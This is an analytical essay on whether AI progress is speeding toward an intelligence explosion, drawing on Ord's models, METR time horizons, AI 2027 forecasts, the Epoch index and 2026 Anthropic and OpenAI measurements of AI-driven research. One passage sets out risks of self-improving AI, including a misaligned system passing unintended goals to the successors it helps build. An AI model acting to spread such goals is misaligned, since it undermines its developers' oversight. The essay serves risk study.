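Given the work involved, Ord doubts that any loop in which AI improves AI can become arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving how models are trained takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Eth and Davidson have suggested that AI systems might also learn to train their successors faster, but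 Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

The continuous models can still be useful despite the theorem. Ord doubts that anyone who works on them expects progress to actually become infinite, and he agrees with Sandberg that a hyperbola can describe progress well until it gets close to that point. But the theorem does rule out inferring "vertical" from "faster than exponential", because progress that comes in discrete rounds with a minimum length can easily be faster than exponential but can never become vertical.

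### What measurements can and cannot settle

Suppose an AI company finds that its systems improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. In the power-law model, this would mean that A will reach infinity in a finite time. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and always stays finite.

Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a blow-up unless one already knows the formula. The blow-up condition depends on the whole path to infinity, and growth that is slow on one stretch can be faster on a later one. He accepts that returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 some evidence against it. It would also help to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests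 requiring AI companies to report those times.

In Kendiukhov's model, progress depends on the ability of whoever does the engineering. As long as people do it, their ability is constant and AI grows exponentially. When AI becomes as able as its engineers, it replaces them, and growth turns hyperbolic. His 2020 illustration uses processor speed as a crude stand-in for intelligence. Speed starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, so it reaches the human level after ten years and becomes infinite just over two years later. Data from the first ten years would fit an exponential perfectly and give no sign of the hyperbolic growth to come. In practice, AI would probably start to help before it could replace the engineers, and Kendiukhov thinks the nature of the later growth might show up then.

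The choice of scale matters less for a strict singularity than it did in the argument about chess ratings. If A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two scales can change whether growth is exponential, but not whether it becomes infinite by a finite date. This does not hold when one of the scales has a maximum, as in Hutter's chess example. Ord thinks that time horizons, the length of task an AI system can complete, could become infinite in the same way.

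### Four phases and a plateau

Ord's own sketch of an intelligence explosion has four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each round. The growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into the top of an S-curve.

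In a hypothetical example, each generation of AI takes six months and is 20% better than the last, so AI improves by 44% a year. AI systems then start to make each generation 10% shorter than the one before. If this could go on forever, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. If no generation can be shorter than a week, the shortening ends after 31 generations, about two months before the five years are up, when AI is 285 times better than at the start. After that, with 52 generations a year, AI improves about 13,000-fold a year until it gets near the ceiling. This is not strictly a singularity, though the difference might not matter to people living through it.

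The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself, and Ord lists several possible reasons. The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design that runs on the same computers, and the best silicon chip may be far from what physics allows. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Progress could also stall early because of a weakness in the system that started it. Ord doesn't estimate where the ceiling lies or how short the rounds could become, so his sketch describes the order of events but not their timing or size.

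In the July interview, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, although he still finds one credible. Progress might flatten off as problems become more complex. But he thinks AI research could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI systems only sped up progress tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of human-only progress each year.

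He gives four reasons to worry about such a speed-up. Work on making AI more capable might accelerate more than work on making it safe. A system with goals its makers did not intend could pass them on to every later system it helps to build. Society could also skip the intermediate stages in which people learn from the smaller harms that weaker systems cause. Finally, leads would widen, because a company that reached the tenfold speed-up six months before its nearest rival would make five years of progress in the time its rival made half a year's.

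## Task lengths and capability scores: is AI progress bending upward?

If AI systems help to build better ones, as in the models above, AI should improve faster and faster. Researchers look for this mainly in two measures. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single number. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. But a curve becomes vertical only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, and one change of pace could just lead to a steeper exponential.

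### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
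2. It hires professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a b of about 0.8:

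| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The actual results are less smooth than the curve. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR timed professionals who were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can replace an employee for two hours. A thousand separate one-hour problems also count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and it found that AI systems do substantially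 worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### A doubling time of seven months, or four, or three

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time again:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
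|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to about a month of full-time work. That would happen in the summer of 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, in September 2027 if it takes 131 days, and in February 2027 if it takes 89 days.

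The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time even though the AI systems had not changed. METR's estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

The doubling times also get shorter down each column. Continuing acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single change of pace, because the three periods overlap. Suppose the doubling time was 210 days until the end of 2023 and 90 days for the next two years, and that new models came out at a steady rate. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon for each period would then give doubling times of about 166 days since 2019, 106 days since 2023 and 90 days since 2024.

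*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the January update, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, but once that spending makes up a large share of their computing budgets, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do.

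Doubling times for separate years would be better evidence of a continuing bend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. At these rates a year contains only two or three doublings, so one unusually good model can change that year's figure considerably.

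Some of the acceleration may come from measuring task length in human working time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

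A system that improves at a constant rate would cross this flat stretch quickly and then appear to slow down. METR's figures fit this pattern. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 80 days. From there to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled roughly every 110 days. The margins of error for single models are wide, but these three show no sign that doubling times keep shrinking.

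Errors in the measure of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than their growth trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make it underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert and therefore how fast the horizon grows.

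METR made another correction in March 2026 to fix a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best AI systems could complete so many of METR's tasks that their horizons became hard to estimate. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about the same as the January estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress, while the upper end would mean more than three and a half doublings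 in under three months.

METR then estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in May it added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A lower bound can't show whether growth is speeding up. The longest tasks also had the weakest human data, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer than the old ones and in some cases more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment.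 When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Exponential growth that continues to such long tasks is evidence against an early plateau, but it isn't an upward bend. The trend also applies mainly to work that a program can check.

### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In its timelines forecast, the group gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

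If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next three take 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. This is the growth equation with φ at about 1.15. Starting from a horizon of one hour:

| Months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 16.4 | 32 hours | 17 hours |
| 26 | 1,024 hours | 91 hours |
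| 35 | about 1 million hours | about 440 hours |
| 40 | infinite | 1,024 hours |

A person needs about six months of full-time work for 1,024 hours, and about 500 years for a million.

The forecasters argued that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can carry out a one-month project already has most of the abilities needed for a two-month one. They also argued that an AI system's horizon must become infinite if AI ever gets as good as people at tasks of every length.

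In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique, objecting that the forecasters had little evidence for the shrinking doubling times and that the built-in blow-up largely determines the forecast whatever the data. On the curve in the table, for example, a system that starts with a horizon of one second reaches 1,024 hours only ten months later than one that starts with a horizon of one hour. With a constant doubling time, the delay is 47 months. A forecast that depends so little on whether today's systems can work for a second or an hour is not really an extrapolation from today's systems.

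METR also found that an exponential fitted its data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. But a bend as gentle as this one is hard to rule out, because after 16 months the two columns differ by less than one doubling, while the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covers more than three and a half doublings.

Eli Lifland, the lead author of the timelines forecast, replied by correcting some mistakes and defending the assumption that doublings get easier. The group's replacement model of December 2025 still allowed for that possibility, but put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. Early in 2026 the group graded its scenario and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 40 months in the example become 62. A slow start therefore delays the blow-up, but it doesn't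 show whether doubling times shrink.

There was earlier reason to doubt the accelerating AI 2027 curve, based on time horizons at the 80% level. In August 2025 a commenter called β-redex, replying to tdo, pointed out that the curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, so the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and on its old tasks the 50% horizon only about doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

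The writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasts are less accurate for real work than for benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that both the AI 2027 curve and extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do at companies such as OpenAI and Google. He writes that the length of task AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast predicts.

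Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on the level but are less clear on the rate. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
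|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but was still several times shorter than the 16 hours METR had reported for Mythos Preview in the spring. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because most of the improvement came on long tasks that the agents still often failed. The calculation extrapolates a long way from two data points, especially at 80%. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, mentions OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

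In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses other evidence to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He writes that progress at Anthropic was several months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule by the autumn of 2026. His *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project and others moved their forecasts earlier in response. Both he and Naam could be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the scenario with the speed of AI development and Naam is comparing it with the length of tasks.

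### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI built its index to avoid relying on any one set of tasks. Tests of AI go out of date once the best systems get almost everything right, so Epoch links many tests of different difficulty into one scale. In outline, it assumes that a system's score on a test is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then place two systems on the same scale even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other systems' scores link those tests.

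The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, an increase in pace of about 90%. A later estimate, covering late 2024 to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. If progress on the index had kept accelerating, the later figure should have been clearly higher, so the public record looks like two straight lines that meet in 2024.

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on these fields, where a program can check the answers. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which tests machine learning without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could easily have missed one. Still, the change in 2024 may be due more to a training method that suits checkable problems than to a general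 speed-up of AI.

OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian report. That is slightly faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, but the two figures cover different periods and the gap is too small to count as a second bend.

Stronger evidence of acceleration came from Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's main result. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration.

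The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Without the newest of them, the company had estimated a factor of 1.7. Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump with Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it, can explain the data from public models alone. He thinks the internal models rule out this explanation.

Over a short period, a one-time jump in capability is easy to confuse with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 9 points at once. Progress that year is 1.9 times the normal rate, but if nothing else changes, the average over three years is only 1.3 times the normal rate, so later data would reveal the difference. Several internal models in a row have scored above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more likely, but they cover only a few months.

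Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's other reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used for comparison, the factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR's overall range for the factor is 1.3 to 3. METR says the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

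Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result still makes it harder to say that AI progress changed pace only once, but it covers one company and one year, which is too little to establish a trend of repeated acceleration.

### The same progress on different scales

Time horizons have grown exponentially while the Epoch index has risen in straight lines. The two don't conflict. Like chess ratings, the index adds a fixed number of points for each multiplication of the odds of success, whereas the horizon counts hours. If every five points on the index double the horizon, steady progress of 15 points a year looks like this on three scales:

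| Months | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on a fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 155 | 8 hours | 75% |
| 8 | 160 | 16 hours | 90% |
| 12 | 165 | 32 hours | 96% |
| 16 | 170 | 64 hours | 99% |

Here too, the shape of the curve depends on the choice of scale.

The number of points needed to double the horizon could also change. If AI 2027 is right that longer tasks require fewer new skills, the first doubling might take five points, the next 4.5, the next 4.05 and so on. The horizon would then become infinite at 200 points, 40 months after the start, even though the index kept rising by 15 points a year. The upward bend would come entirely from measuring difficulty in hours, so an accelerating horizon doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

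For the same reason, a change of pace on one scale is more informative than the shape of the curve. Anthropic's scores rose faster than before on the same index, which is harder to explain by a fixed relabelling of the scale, unless points are easier to gain at the upper end.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord separates such cases using a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which came from how the equations measured space and time and disappeared in other coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre of the black hole. If a measure of AI becomes infinite, the infinity could likewise be an artefact of the units.

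### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10% of its working hours, and this share falls by one percentage point a month. The mean time between failures is 10 hours at first, 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine. After ten months the system makes no mistakes and the figure is infinite. The curve has a vertical asymptote, even though the system improved by the same amount every month.

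METR's time horizon is a similar measure. Ord writes that a system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning continually, learning from few examples or thinking creatively. Other systems could also be far more capable than it at the same kinds of task, by solving much harder problems or using much less computing power.

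People, like AI systems, fail more often as tasks get longer, so a horizon can also be defined as the task length beyond which an AI system does worse than people. A horizon defined this way can become infinite even sooner. The forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* concerns a horizon of this kind, and the figure in its title is about 840,000 years.

Suppose the system starts with a lead over people on one-hour tasks and loses a tenth of that initial lead each time task length doubles. It falls behind after ten doublings, at 1,024 hours. If it loses only a hundredth each time, it falls behind after a hundred doublings, at more than 10³⁰ hours. If it loses nothing, it never falls behind. A small change in how quickly its success rate declines can therefore change the horizon from months to infinity. One participant in the discussion expected that better incentives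 would improve people's performance on the long tasks, which would make the horizon finite again until AI caught up with the new standard.

This weakens the argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite because human-level AI would have no limit on task length. The argument may be correct, but an infinite horizon would mean that AI had matched people at long tasks. That would be important, but it could happen while AI was improving at a steady rate. Ord also notes that the horizon measures duration, not speed. Being able to complete a ten-year project doesn't necessarily shorten the generation time.

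## What AI laboratories measured in 2026

A longer time horizon means that AI systems can do harder work. It doesn't show that they speed up research, which they must do if highly capable AI is to accelerate technological change. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Both companies produced these figures from internal records that outsiders mostly can't check.

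### Four-fifths of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that its records attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Even for production code, 80% is probably too low, because the records miss some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that other software generated.

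The share of code written by Claude doesn't measure how much code is produced in total. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but total output hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is also 80%, but output is five times as high. Anthropic's experience is closer to the second case. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount merged per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years.

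Anthropic says that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the amount of code without accounting for quality. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. But Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer work on those errors for four years, so the fixes did not speed up the next model by that much.

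In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

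The Indian Express reports that by October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. These numbers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Infobae reports that METR gave them very little weight, partly because people answered without much effort and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

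### The work that Claude "leads"

Writing code is only one part of AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to measure how much of the whole process AI performs. The company calls its prototype the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 to AL5. These are the levels that matter most here:

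- AL0: AI plays no part in the work.
- AL3: AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no person involved, from spotting a problem to putting the solution into use.

Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal documents to rate AI's role in its work. In August, Claude led 26% of the work. AI at least collaborated on more than 90%, and none was rated AL5. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share at 1% in March. By either account, the increase took about half a year.

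The index is broader than a count of lines of code, and it would be hard to inflate by writing longer programs. But it measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. A task still counts as led by Claude if it waits two days for a supervisor's approval. Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That would be a very large workforce if each agent did as much as a person, but the company hasn't shown how much each one does.

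### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" by the deadline it had set itself a year earlier. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company used its own measurements to judge that it had met the goal.

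Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

If a day of an agent's time were worth a day of a researcher's, the research workforce would have quadrupled. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome, so this figure is approximate.

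People also continued to decide what to study and which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The agents were much more useful for fixing broken experiments. Several teams had held regular sessions to help colleagues with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. This comes closer to measuring research than lines of code do, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew a lot over the same period. It warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as the individual measures.

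### From automated work to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days. The remaining 20 days' work still takes 20 days, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. If the automated part took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, and the speed-up would be fivefold. This is Thorstad's bottleneck, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

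speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The share in the formula has to be a share of time, so it would be a mistake to use Anthropic's 80%, which is a share of code. If researchers spent 30% of their time programming and AI made four-fifths of that programming ten times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.3 times faster.

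The automation index is a better fit, but it does not measure s. Suppose the index measures time, and that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work, collaborates on 64% and has no part in the 10% that people do alone. If the work Claude leads goes ten times faster and the collaborative work twice as fast, the company's work as a whole goes 2.2 times faster. If those speedups are only 3 and 1.3, the overall speedup is 1.5. The index is consistent with both results.

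As AI speeds up some parts of a project, the parts it can't speed up take a larger share of the time, growing from 20% to 71% in the 100-day project. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude check proposed changes too. In a test on past code, this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website, which is useful but far from enough to replace human review.

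One reply is that people can run several projects at once. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, researchers who spend all their time choosing them can each steer far more work. This is true, and it is how a company would reach the fivefold limit in practice. But every additional project needs chips, and Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue.

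An episode at OpenAI in August suggests how scarce chips are. The company restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns, and computing use by the affected experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers put about 85% of the freed capacity back to use by moving work to other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, although some may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

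Limited computing power could also reconcile the staff's estimates with slower progress overall. In the earlier example, where labor and experiments start out equally important and can't easily replace each other (an elasticity of 0.5), 12 times as much labor makes research only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's employees could therefore be right that they work 12 times as fast, even if the company advances only about twice as fast, or their estimates could be wrong.

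### Whether AI can choose the next step

The limit that Amdahl's law places on the overall speedup would rise if AI also took over the remaining work, much of which is deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic has tested Claude on this in several ways, and Claude has done best where people had already chosen the goal.

In one test, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so a real training run would not become 52 times faster, and the comparison with a person on the same program is more informative.

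In a second, more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a group of agents an AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

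The third test measured judgment directly. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had started on a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

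Anthropic picked these moments because the researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is evidence that Claude is getting better at such decisions, but the two sets together suggest that a good researcher still adds a lot.

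Anthropic doubts that this matters as much as critics think, because ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that kind of work. But someone has to decide which of many possible fixes should get computing power, and that choice becomes more important as ideas become easier to produce.

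Naam says the length of task that OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success has grown slowly. If that is right, researchers will have to keep checking most long tasks, and the human share of the work will shrink slowly even as agents attempt more.

### Has the pace doubled?

Counting automated tasks doesn't show how fast a company is progressing, so Anthropic also looks at the pace of progress itself. In the system card (technical document) for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, the company found no sustained doubling of that pace attributable to AI. This test is demanding because progress has to become twice as fast and stay that fast, with AI as the cause.

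Even so, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. Six weeks later, METR's outside assessment gave a central estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's overall range and 2.6 at the top. METR's findings therefore don't show whether AI has doubled the pace.

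Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

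There is some reason to prefer METR's figures to Anthropic's. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but admitting to it can also trigger the company's own safety commitments. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models.

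Even so, METR had to work with data that Anthropic supplied. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* identifies a general problem in that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from what companies choose to release.

### A faster pace or a self-sustaining one

A lasting doubling of the pace would not be a singularity in either sense, because it would raise the exponential growth rate only once. The growth rate would keep rising only if the gains from better AI outweighed the growing difficulty of the problems, which is the condition r > 1 in the models of AI improving AI.

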